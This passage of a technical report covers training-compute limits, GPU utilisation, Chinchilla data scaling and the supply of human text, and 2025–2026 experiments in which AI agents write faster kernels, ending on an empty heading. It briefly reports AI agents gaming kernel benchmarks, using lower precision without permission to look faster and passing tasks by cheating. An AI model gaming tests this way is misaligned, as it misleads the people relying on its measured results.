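Tensor parallelism needs by far the most communication, so companies try to keep it within groups of chips that share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range connection. Running a job over InfiniBand, a slower network between machines, can reduce its performance by 43 percent, according to *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler*, a blog post by SkyPilot, which sells software for placing jobs on chips. Assigning machines at random, without regard to their location, can make a job on a 512-GPU cluster two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

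Pipeline parallelism needs little communication, but chips have to wait for one another. While the first part of the model works on the first tokens, the later parts have nothing to do. With $P$ parts and a batch cut into $m$ pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

$$\frac{P-1}{P-1+m}$$

With four parts and an undivided batch, chips are idle 75 percent of the time. Cutting the batch into 12 pieces reduces this to 20 percent, but smaller pieces mean fewer tokens per multiplication, which pushes the work back towards the memory limit. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing part of the calculation, but it needs about twice the memory.

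### What limits the speed of a single run

Adding chips cannot speed up a training run indefinitely, because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Larger batches allow fewer steps, but with diminishing returns. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, a step at the "critical batch size" makes half as much progress as a step with an infinitely large batch. Doubling the batch from there raises this to two thirds, so a step with twice the computation makes only 1.33 times the progress.

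Each training step also has a minimum duration because every layer has to wait for the output of the one before it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds of unavoidable delay for each multiplication and the data exchange that follows. A model with 100 blocks does 400 multiplications in sequence per step, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds however many chips are used. A three-month run can therefore have at most about 2.2 billion steps, or 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens at 4 million tokens per step. With 20 tokens per parameter and six operations per parameter for each token, the largest possible three-month run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

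Data movement becomes a problem much earlier. In their simulations of H100 clusters, utilisation began to fall markedly at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute of the largest training run of the time. The estimate is very sensitive to how fast the critical batch size grows with model size. If it grows as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, utilisation falls markedly only at 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

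Hardware has since eased the data movement problem. NVLink used to connect only the chips in one machine, typically eight, and now connects all 72 in one of NVIDIA's newer racks. The 2024 simulations suggest that this should help, since connecting every H100 at NVLink speed kept utilisation from falling until 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Later measurements also show low utilisation in runs far too small to reach these limits. Pedersen and colleagues collected data on 608 training jobs from August and September 2025, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. Utilisation averaged 25.1 percent and did not fall steadily as jobs got larger. It averaged 17 percent for jobs on 768 GPUs and 35 percent for jobs on 1,024. Even at their peak rate, 5,888 H100s would perform less than 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. Much of the present waste must therefore have other causes, some of which engineers or AI systems can fix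 with better software.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the exact effect of a faster kernel on a whole run. Say a run takes one unit of time and a kernel accounts for a share $p$ of it. If the kernel becomes $s$ times faster, its share shrinks to $p/s$ while the remaining $1-p$ stays the same. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the law:

$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

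Matrix multiplications typically take 60 to 80 percent of GPU time in large models, according to Jaber and Jaber. At 60 percent, doubling their speed makes the run 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43x faster. Even if they took no time, the other 40 percent would remain, so the run would be only 2.5x faster.

The NVIDIA library kernel timed above could be made at most 1.5x faster, which would make the whole run 1.25x faster if the kernel took 60 percent of the time. If AI also made everything else in the run five times faster, the run would take 0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48 of its original time, a gain of 2.1x. So a large speedup on a single kernel is weak evidence of a large speedup for the whole run. *SOLAR* (2026) calculates that unoptimised code for the problems in one popular test of AI-written kernels runs 4 to 55 times slower than the hardware limit on average, depending on the level of difficulty, but few companies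 train frontier models with unoptimised code.

### The utilisation ceiling

If precision and the number of operations stay fixed, the most that faster code can speed up a whole run is 1 divided by its current utilisation, or 2.5x for a run at 40 percent. Genewein and colleagues cite a sixfold yearly gain from algorithmic progress. At that pace, a factor of 2.5 takes log 2.5 / log 6 = 0.51 years, so perfect code would be equivalent to about six months of algorithmic progress, and companies could get that gain only once.

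Many runs start well below 40 percent. The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reported that xAI, which had around 500,000 GPUs, was getting about 11 percent. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40. NVIDIA's own measurements of language-model training in 2026 averaged 17.2 percent, with 30 to 40 percent in the best-tuned runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for pretraining on newer B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after each restart.

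| Training runs | Utilisation | Largest gain, at 100% | Largest gain, at a more realistic 80% | Months of sixfold-a-year progress, at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 11% | 9.1x | 7.3x | 15 |
| NVIDIA, language-model average | 17.2% | 5.8x | 4.7x | 12 |
| Beam, pretraining | 21% | 4.8x | 3.8x | 10 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 608 jobs | 25.1% | 4.0x | 3.2x | 9 |
| A well-tuned run | 40% | 2.5x | 2.0x | 6 |

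Some of the gains in the upper rows would come from adopting practices that good engineers already follow. The gains are also spread over jobs of very different importance, since teams rarely tune a small experiment as carefully as a large final run. AI could tune the code that nobody had time for, which would let teams run more experiments on the same compute. A shortage of compute for experiments may limit research more than a shortage for the final run.

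Reported utilisation can be badly wrong. One job in the data of Pedersen and colleagues appeared to reach 54 percent, which would allow less than a doubling in speed, but the software had counted operations that the model never performed. With the correct count, utilisation was 18 percent and the maximum speedup was 5.4x.

Low utilisation can also exaggerate the room for improvement. A model that writes text one token at a time must reload its parameters for each token, so memory bandwidth often limits how fast it can generate answers, including the attempts that reinforcement learning needs. In those cases, the useful measure is how much of the memory bandwidth the code uses. One of Jaber and Jaber's memory-limited kernels reached 2,800 of the H100's roughly 3,350 gigabytes a second. Although it barely used the chip's arithmetic capacity, no rewrite that moved the same bytes could make it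 more than 1.2x faster.

### What moves the ceiling

Lower precision raises the peak rate itself. In NVIDIA's GB200 systems, each chip can in theory do four times as many operations a second on 4-bit numbers as on BF16. Pedersen and colleagues measured about 3.4x for large multiplications. At the theoretical fourfold rate, a run at 40 percent of the BF16 peak could become ten times faster, compared with 2.5 times if it stayed in BF16. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that the utilisation of a 4-bit run can exceed 100 percent when measured against the BF16 peak.

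The higher peak speed of low-precision arithmetic helps only if arithmetic was the bottleneck. Pedersen and colleagues followed a pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and BF16 arithmetic. During debugging, the engineers switched all the arithmetic to BF16 several times, and the run continued at roughly the same speed.

Lower precision is also partly a matter of algorithm design. Fewer bits mean larger rounding errors, so researchers have to find a training method that tolerates them and then check that the finished model is as good as before, which they can't do by timing the code. Lin and colleagues treated lower precision as cheating when AI agents used it without permission to make their kernels look faster.

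Sparsity changes the work in a similar way. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a few of the experts, so the model does less arithmetic for its size. But this splits the tokens among many separate multiplications, so with 64 experts and one expert per token, an H100 needs about 19,000 tokens at a time, instead of 300, to keep its Tensor Cores busy. The H100 also supports a second kind of sparsity, which doubles the peak rate if the matrices contain zeros in a fixed pattern, but researchers then have to train a model that works well with those zeros.

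Some operations can be removed without changing the model. To save memory, many training runs discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from three units of work to four. Useful work then cannot exceed 75 percent of the hardware's peak. Better memory management can avoid some of this recalculation, which counts as a code improvement. An optimiser that reaches the same training loss in fewer steps also saves operations, but it counts as an algorithmic improvement because it leaves utilisation unchanged.

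A new generation of chips raises the maximum speed available to everyone. The GB200's BF16 peak is 2,500 trillion operations a second per chip, about 2.5 times that of the H100. Perfect code would bring the same gain to a run at 40 percent of peak. New chips also create more work for kernel writers. Lin and colleagues argue that engineers working by hand cannot indefinitely keep up with new hardware features and more complex models. If so, AI-written kernels could bring a new gain with each generation, but only as often as new chips appear.

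### Why new hardware takes longer than new code

An AI agent can test a kernel almost immediately. Jaber and Jaber's agent takes about 90 seconds to edit a kernel, check the results and time it, which allows 300 to 400 attempts in a night. A chip designer waits months for a factory to manufacture a finished design, and a serious mistake means repeating that wait. AI already helps with chip design, but it does not remove the wait for manufacture.

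Finished chips then need a building, cooling and electricity. Construction and grid connections depend on permits, equipment and skilled workers, and can take years. Training can't start until the chips are installed and running, which may be months after the building is ready. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis expected the site to have room for the world's largest training cluster by the third quarter of 2025, but full-scale training to begin only in early 2026. xAI also still had to raise the money for the GPUs.

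Companies have nevertheless expanded quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Over those two years, its computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.7 million. Most of that growth needed more electricity. In 2025, electricity use rose 3.2-fold, while computing power per watt rose only about 1.4-fold.

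At OpenAI's average pace, a 2.5x increase in computing power takes about eight months. But the company has to order the chips and arrange the power well in advance, while better code runs on the machines it already has. If xAI doubled its 11 percent utilisation, it would gain as much useful computation as it would by adding 500,000 GPUs at 11 percent. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing capacity, that many H100s would draw more than half a gigawatt.

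A company can also get more chips without waiting for new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of over a million H100s at the end of 2025. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their frontier laboratories may have used less than half of that share. A laboratory could therefore increase its computing power faster than the world's supply grows by renting chips or taking them over from other uses, until the owners were unwilling to give up more.

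## Data scaling laws and the limited supply of human text

Better code and extra chips both give a company more useful computation, but a larger training run also needs more text. Scaling laws show how much more, and combining them with estimates of how much people have written shows when human text could start to limit training.

### The Chinchilla formula

A fixed amount of training compute can pay for a large model that sees little text or a smaller one that sees more. To find the best balance, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

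$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. These letters are unrelated to those in the growth models. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters to represent all the patterns in language. The third, the data term, is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, while $A$ and $B$ set their size.

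Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result with a model called Chinchilla, which gave the formula its usual name. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed Gopher, which used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

The published Chinchilla constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. The published constants implied that a model should get about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had only 20. The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the error worse. The corrected constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$,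 $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$, which give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original Chinchilla paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 whichever counts they used.

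With 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024, the data term is 2085.43 / (1.5 × 10¹³)^0.3658, or 0.032. With 300 trillion, a common estimate of the usable stock of human text, it is 0.011. This twentyfold increase in text lowers the loss by 0.021. The same increase from 0.75 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers it by 0.063, three times as much.

These numbers are small compared with the total loss of about 1.9, but nearly all of that total is $E$, which no model can remove. For a model with 750 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the removable loss is only 0.067, and the data term is almost half of it.

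The example illustrates diminishing returns, but it is a poor guide to the loss of a real run, because 300 trillion tokens is 600 times the largest dataset in the original experiments. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested such extrapolation by fitting the formula to small runs and applying it to runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

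### How the demand for text grows

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so $C \approx 6ND$. The best split of a given $C$ is the one where moving a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Because α and β are almost equal, this happens at nearly the same ratio of tokens to parameters for every size of run. With 20 tokens per parameter, $N = D/20$, and therefore

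$$C \approx 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3D^2, \qquad D \approx \sqrt{C/0.3}$$

A run with 100 times more compute needs √100 = 10 times more text and a model 10 times larger. With the corrected exponents, the figures are 9.4 times the text and 10.6 times the parameters. Under an earlier scaling law from 2020, a tenfold increase in compute called for only 1.8 times more text, and a hundredfold increase for about 3.2 times more. If that law had been right, human text would last much longer.

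A gain in algorithmic efficiency can either reduce or increase the demand for text. Suppose a new method has a compute multiplier of 4 because the model learns as much from one token as it used to learn from four. A company can then reach the old loss with a quarter of the text. If it instead spends the same compute as before on a better model, the best choice is to train a model twice as large on half as much text. But if the multiplier is 4 because each parameter is as effective as four used to be, the best choice is to train a model half as large on twice as much text.

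| Source of the fourfold gain | Text needed for the same loss | Best amount of text for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Each token teaches four times as much | A quarter | Half |
| Each parameter does the work of four | The same | Double |
| A twofold gain in both | Half | The same |

The figures are exact if α and β are equal. In a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips, text would become less of a constraint if AI kept finding ways to learn more from each token, and more of one if AI mainly found ways to use each parameter better.

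### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), the best-known forecast of the supply, estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Google's index contains about 250 billion web pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give an estimate of roughly 440 trillion tokens for the whole index. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion.

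The effective stock is this raw stock adjusted for quality and repetition. After duplicates are removed, between 10 and 40 percent of web text is good enough to train on, and training on the same text several times is equivalent to having two to five times as much of it. For example, if a fifth of the text is usable and repetition has the effect of tripling it, a raw stock of 510 trillion tokens becomes an effective stock of 306 trillion.

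Villalobos and colleagues predicted demand by combining two projections. One extended the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4x a year, from 10 trillion tokens. The other used expected growth in compute and the square-root rule above. Their median estimate for when a single training run would use the whole stock was 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032. Such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

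The forecast date is earlier if companies train models on more text than is optimal for their size. Many do, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. With five times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the forecast moved to 2027, and with a hundred times, to 2025.

Extra text does not much delay the date when the stock runs out. When demand grows 2.4x a year, doubling the stock adds only nine and a half months. Private messages and closed social media would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would add a year and a half, and it would gravely violate users' privacy. They also calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

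The size of the effective stock also depends on what researchers know how to use. The 2022 version of the forecast counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted they would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that models could train on the same text more than once. These two findings account for most of the thirtyfold increase in the estimate.

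### Training sets in 2026

Published training sets have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed. At the forecast rate of 2.4x a year, the largest would have reached about 58 trillion tokens by mid-2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, slightly less than the 36 trillion that the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists for Alibaba's Qwen 3 in May 2025. Other recent sets are smaller. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on 22 trillion, about 10 trillion of them synthetic.

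Published training set sizes grew only 2.2-fold in the roughly two years from Llama 3 to DeepSeek-V4, which was trained on 33 trillion tokens. At that pace, a single run would need 300 trillion tokens in early 2032. If training sets instead grew 2.4x a year from 33 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028, close to the median forecast. The largest American developers generally keep the size of their training sets secret, so theirs may have kept to this faster trend.

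It is also harder to tell whether a modern model uses more text than the best balance requires, because the Chinchilla formula describes dense models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. Its training data amounts to 21 tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted, or about 670 if only the parameters used for each token are counted.

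Researchers still rely on the 2024 estimate. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites it to justify experiments in which a model has only a tenth of the natural text it needs. The paper calls a shortage of this size typical of what frontier training faces on current trends.

Some kinds of text will run short well before the total does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) names mathematics, good code, medicine and languages other than English, and notes that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Some of the web's growth also isn't human text. DeepSeek filters out mass-produced automatic pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, in which models get worse by learning from other models' output.

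### Training on the same text more than once

A company that runs short of text can train on the same text more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. In the main early study of repetition, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on limited amounts of C4, a set of filtered web pages. They also tried adding computer code and loosening the quality filters. Up to about four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as new text. According to the summary in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), further epochs brought useful gains until about the sixteenth and stopped helping at around 40.

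The study fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth less than the one before:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

$U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^{*}$ controls how quickly repetitions lose value. With $R^{*}$ at 15, which is consistent with the study's results, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of new text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that effective data has a ceiling, which here is 16 epochs of new text. In their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repetition could multiply effective data by at most 5, because getting close to the ceiling wastes so much compute.

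In this formula extra epochs never raise the loss, but in practice they can. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes training models with 300 million parameters on a fixed set of 200 million tokens, which is less than one token per parameter, compared with the usual 20. As the number of epochs increased, the loss fell at first and then rose because the models overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of their training text that did not help with new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen overfitting, but they left out most of those runs when they fitted their formula.

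Later work therefore looks for the lowest loss a model can reach when trained on a fixed set of text with plentiful compute. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists three ways to use the extra compute: more epochs, a larger model, or stronger regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting). *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) argues that researchers should predict this lowest loss instead of the whole training curve, because the lowest loss depends less on the exact training settings.

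A larger model can make up for missing text only to a point. With 300 trillion tokens and the best model size for them, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a removable loss of 0.023. Even an infinitely large model would have a removable loss of 0.011, from the data term. With unlimited text, reaching 0.011 would take about 80 times as much compute, so once text runs out, larger models can provide at most the equivalent of that 80-fold increase. They also use compute less and less efficiently as they grow. Villalobos and colleagues made a similar calculation and found a plateau after about two orders of magnitude.

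Developers already repeat some of their best text. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes a model that trained first on two samples of 10 trillion tokens each and then twice on a carefully selected set of one trillion tokens.

### From text to tasks with verifiers

In pretraining, the model predicts the next word of a document, and the actual next word shows whether the prediction was right. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text, so the developer has to supply tasks and verifiers. The model can attempt one task a thousand times without any new human writing, as long as the verifier can distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

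Tasks lose their value as models improve. A pass-or-fail result carries the most information, one bit, when the model passes half the time. The average falls to 0.08 bits when the model passes 99 percent of its attempts, and to zero when it always fails. A better model therefore needs harder tasks, however many easy ones the company has. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it gets any result. Scoring the intermediate steps would extract more from each task, but the paper predicts that this will be a large, one-time gain.

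Good tasks can be expensive. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. The start-up Mechanize builds difficult tasks from existing software by requiring a model to reproduce something that human engineers have already made.

Tasks are easiest to create when a computer can check the answer. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who won. Mathematics and programming also have fairly reliable checks. An expert can write a task that is too hard for any person to solve, as long as the answer is easy to check. A model's successful attempts at the task then become better training data than any human could have written.

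Models learning to do AI research have plenty of code to learn from but much less material on research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth testing. A Forethought writer thinks that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer to other tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to build tasks for most parts of the research process, or record researchers' screens as they work. The obvious way to check a new training idea is to train a model with it, so a shortage of tasks that test such ideas is partly a shortage of compute for experiments.

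### Whether data limits the loop

The disagreement starts with the sources of past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests, much as Beren Millidge does, that most measured algorithmic progress may have come from better data. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering human text and paying human experts, and it may not continue at the same pace. If *r*, the measure of research returns from the growth models, were 1.2 and half of the measured efficiency growth came from such sources, *r* would fall to 0.6 if they were exhausted and not replaced, below the threshold of 1. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likewise argues that scarce data could slow a cycle in which AI builds its own successors.

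The opposing view rests on a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors, which Cunningham and colleagues cite for the claim that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each token. The study estimated that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about 2.5x a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.3x to 6.3x. If the whole gain came from learning more per token, the text needed for a given result would shrink by 2.5x a year, slightly faster than training sets have historically grown. Nobody knows how much of the gain is of this type, but Villalobos and colleagues think it could be enough to make up for running out of new text.

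When a 2024 model matches an older model's loss with fewer tokens, the learning algorithm may have improved, or the tokens may have been better chosen. Training models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, would help to separate the two effects. The distinction matters for recursive self-improvement because a better learning algorithm helps with whatever text is left, while better selection can only find what people have already written.

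Forethought's analysis accepts that much past progress may have come from better data, but argues that this would only slow a self-improvement loop driven by software. The loop does not need ever more text, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. Quality is a bigger concern. Today companies can get good data from human experts and what those experts have built. Once AI is better than any human at a skill, it has to produce even better examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for a long time and learning from the result.

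According to the post, the lack of human examples makes every step slower, but the steps still get shorter, so progress still accelerates. For example, if each step takes 50 percent longer, steps that would have taken 4 months and 1 month take 6 months and 1.5 months. In the growth models, a constant handicap like this reduces the speed but leaves *r* unchanged.

This argument works only if the handicap stays about the same. In the example, it would have to grow from 1.5x to 6x between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. It may well grow somewhat, since checking an answer gets harder when no human can produce a comparable one. Making the examples also takes compute, which the loop needs for experiments and running its AI researchers. Evidence from skills where training data is already close to the best human level would help test the argument. The author considers it plausible that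 progress has not slowed in those areas, which would suggest that the handicap is small.

New discoveries also come without a large literature. Current models learned about the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. If AI invents a replacement, its successors will have only a few papers to learn from, and may do worse research with the new method than with the old one. They could write the missing tutorials, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. Companies could also develop algorithms that learn from fewer examples. There should be room for improvement, since language models train on 100,000 to a million times more tokens than a person takes in over a lifetime. Overall, the author would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take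 more than twice as long.

In a comment on the post, a reader questioned whether the loop could accelerate at all before AI learns from examples about as efficiently as people do. The reader argued that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and that a system that needs huge numbers of examples will always be late. If the reader is right, data would limit the start of the loop, when the post expects AI to be much worse than people at learning from few examples. The post also acknowledges that a lack of suitable data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

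Lack of data is likely to hold back AI for longer in other jobs than in AI research. An AI company can watch its own researchers and build tasks from what they do, but it can't do this for most other jobs. A Forethought author calculates that a thousand people in one occupation could collect 300 years of experience in four months by recording their screens and surroundings. Their employers may refuse, because that experience often gives them an advantage over competitors. The author expects most employers to agree eventually, for a high price or in return for exclusive use of the resulting AI.

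## Experiments in which AI writes faster training and inference code

Kernels are quick to check and time, so they suit controlled experiments. In most experiments in early 2025, researchers asked a model for a kernel and timed the result. By late 2026, the largest experiments had more than a thousand agents searching for kernels at the same time.

### How the search works

Most systems copy the routine of a human kernel engineer. AutoKernel, built by Jaber and Jaber, first profiles a model, recording how much GPU time each kernel takes. It then uses Amdahl's law to rank the kernels by how much a faster version of each would speed up the whole model.

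The agent then edits a single file. A fixed test program compares the new kernel's output with that of a trusted version on a small input, 8 to 10 input shapes, extreme numbers and awkward sizes such as 1,023. It also checks that the same input always gives the same output. If the kernel passes and runs more than 1 percent faster than the best so far, the agent builds on it. Otherwise the system restores the old version. The agent moves on to the next kernel after five failures in a row or two hours, or once the kernel is twice as fast or reaches 90 percent of the chip's peak.

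A search that builds only on its best version so far can get stuck. To avoid this, *KernelArc* (Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) runs several agents that start from different strategies and share notes on what worked and what failed. After repeated failures, an agent has to try a different algorithm or data layout. A separate program tests and times the code, so no agent judges its own work.

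### One search in detail

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a larger search at Amazon. Its problems come from SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's collection of 235 kernel problems taken from 124 AI models. One problem, Quant/030, is a layer of a language model that uses 4-bit numbers. The agents got a definition of the layer in PyTorch, the standard programming library for AI models, but no example kernels.

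Claude Opus 5.5 played two roles in the search. As the controller, it read an archive of every correct kernel so far, with each one's speed and the kernel it was based on. It then chose a kernel to build on, not necessarily the fastest, and wrote a single instruction. As a second agent, it carried out the instruction, compiled the code and ran it on an NVIDIA B200 chip. Once a kernel gave correct results on every test case, the system added it to the archive and the agent stopped. The agents had no memory of their own, so each new one relied on the archive.

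The first kernel ran 6.25x faster than NVIDIA's baseline. When the search had reached 9.71x, the controller assigned an agent to replace the attention code with a version that used the B200's new Tensor Core instructions. The result ran at only 1.52x, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded it. The next agent found that the code needed more registers (the chip's fastest storage) than were available, and raised the speedup to 7.10x. A third agent moved the new attention code into what was then the fastest kernel, raising that kernel's speedup from 12.93x to 13.97x. The path to the eventual 27.36x speedup had 270 steps, 76 of which brought no gain or made the kernel slower.

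It's hard to say how much the detour mattered. The best kernel that did not descend from the 1.52x version reached 24.87x, only 9 percent less than the best overall, even though 93 percent of the kernels in the run came from that version. The speedups are also somewhat high, because Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed than NVIDIA's official test allows. One kernel from this search ran 25.4x faster than the baseline on Amazon's chips and 20.7x faster in the official test.

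### Why more agents did not mean more progress

More than a thousand agents ran at once, but the rate of reliable measurements seems to have limited the search. A kernel can be timed reliably only when it has a GPU to itself, so agents have to queue. At first, each agent kept its GPU locked while a CPU compiled the code. About five other requests were waiting for each GPU, yet the GPUs were busy only 13 percent of the time. Qu and colleagues moved compilation out of the queue and made several smaller fixes, which raised the number of kernels tested per hour 3.6-fold on the same GPUs.

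A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Given equal time, the AI controller found a faster kernel than a fixed search formula on 35 of 38 problems, but it also made 2.4 times as many correct attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, it found the faster kernel on only 15. Forcing agents to read expert reference material brought no measurable gain. Nobody varied the number of agents while keeping everything else the same, so the evidence is indirect, but the pattern looks like a small version of the shortage of experimental compute in the growth models.

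### Results from 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, *KernelBench* found that language models given one attempt per task beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 percent of the benchmark's tasks on average. METR published its own study of automated kernel engineering that month. According to Qu and colleagues, METR removed tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

These early tests measured speedup over existing software, which depends heavily on how slow that software is. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup and how close it came to the hardware limit. SOL-ExecBench therefore scores a kernel by comparing its running time $T_k$ with a baseline time $T_b$ and the calculated limit $T_{\text{SOL}}$ ("SOL" stands for speed of light):

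$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 2 and the new kernel takes 4, the score is 8 / (2 + 8) = 0.8. The kernel is 2.5x faster than the baseline but could still be made twice as fast.

In November 2026, CompoundingKernel ranked first on the three public leaderboards it had entered. Its kernels ran on average 4.40x faster over 209 problems than the baseline, which was PyTorch code that AI agents had optimised. The last column of the table shows the speed of a perfect kernel divided by the speed achieved.

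| Type of problem | Number | Average speedup | Perfect kernel | Speedup still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 94 | 4.04x | about 10x | about 2.5x |
| Several operations combined | 82 | 3.62x | about 10x | about 2.8x |
| Low-precision arithmetic | 33 | 9.19x | about 38x | about 4.1x |

Individual results varied widely around the average. One kernel ran 1,062x faster than the baseline, probably mainly because the baseline was slow, while two ran slower. Results were weakest for plain matrix multiplication and complete layers. One of the two slow kernels, at 0.96x the baseline's speed, was for an attention output projection, which is mostly a matrix multiplication. Kundu and colleagues worked on the same problem. A single agent stalled at a score of 0.441, and their full system reached 0.546, slightly better than the baseline.

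Matrix multiplication is hard to improve because NVIDIA's engineers have spent years tuning it. One of Kundu and colleagues' agents, given eight hours and a detailed human-written guide, wrote a kernel that beat NVIDIA's library by 3.2 percent on one matrix size. The kernel reached 77 percent of the H100's peak, close to the usual practical maximum.

This limits how much kernel agents can speed up a whole training run, since matrix multiplication usually takes most of the time. Suppose it takes 70 percent of the time and becomes 3.2 percent faster, while everything else becomes 4.40x faster. The whole run then becomes about 1.34x faster. A company that has already tuned the rest would gain less. Qu and colleagues expect their kernels to bring smaller gains in real serving software, which already uses tuned libraries.

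Much of the progress since early 2025 comes from letting models test and revise their work. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models a single prompt per problem and no chance to run the code. Even when only the best of five answers counted, kernels from the strongest model, GPT-5.5, averaged 0.88x the speed of PyTorch and beat it on about half of the problems.

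### Anthropic's test with training code

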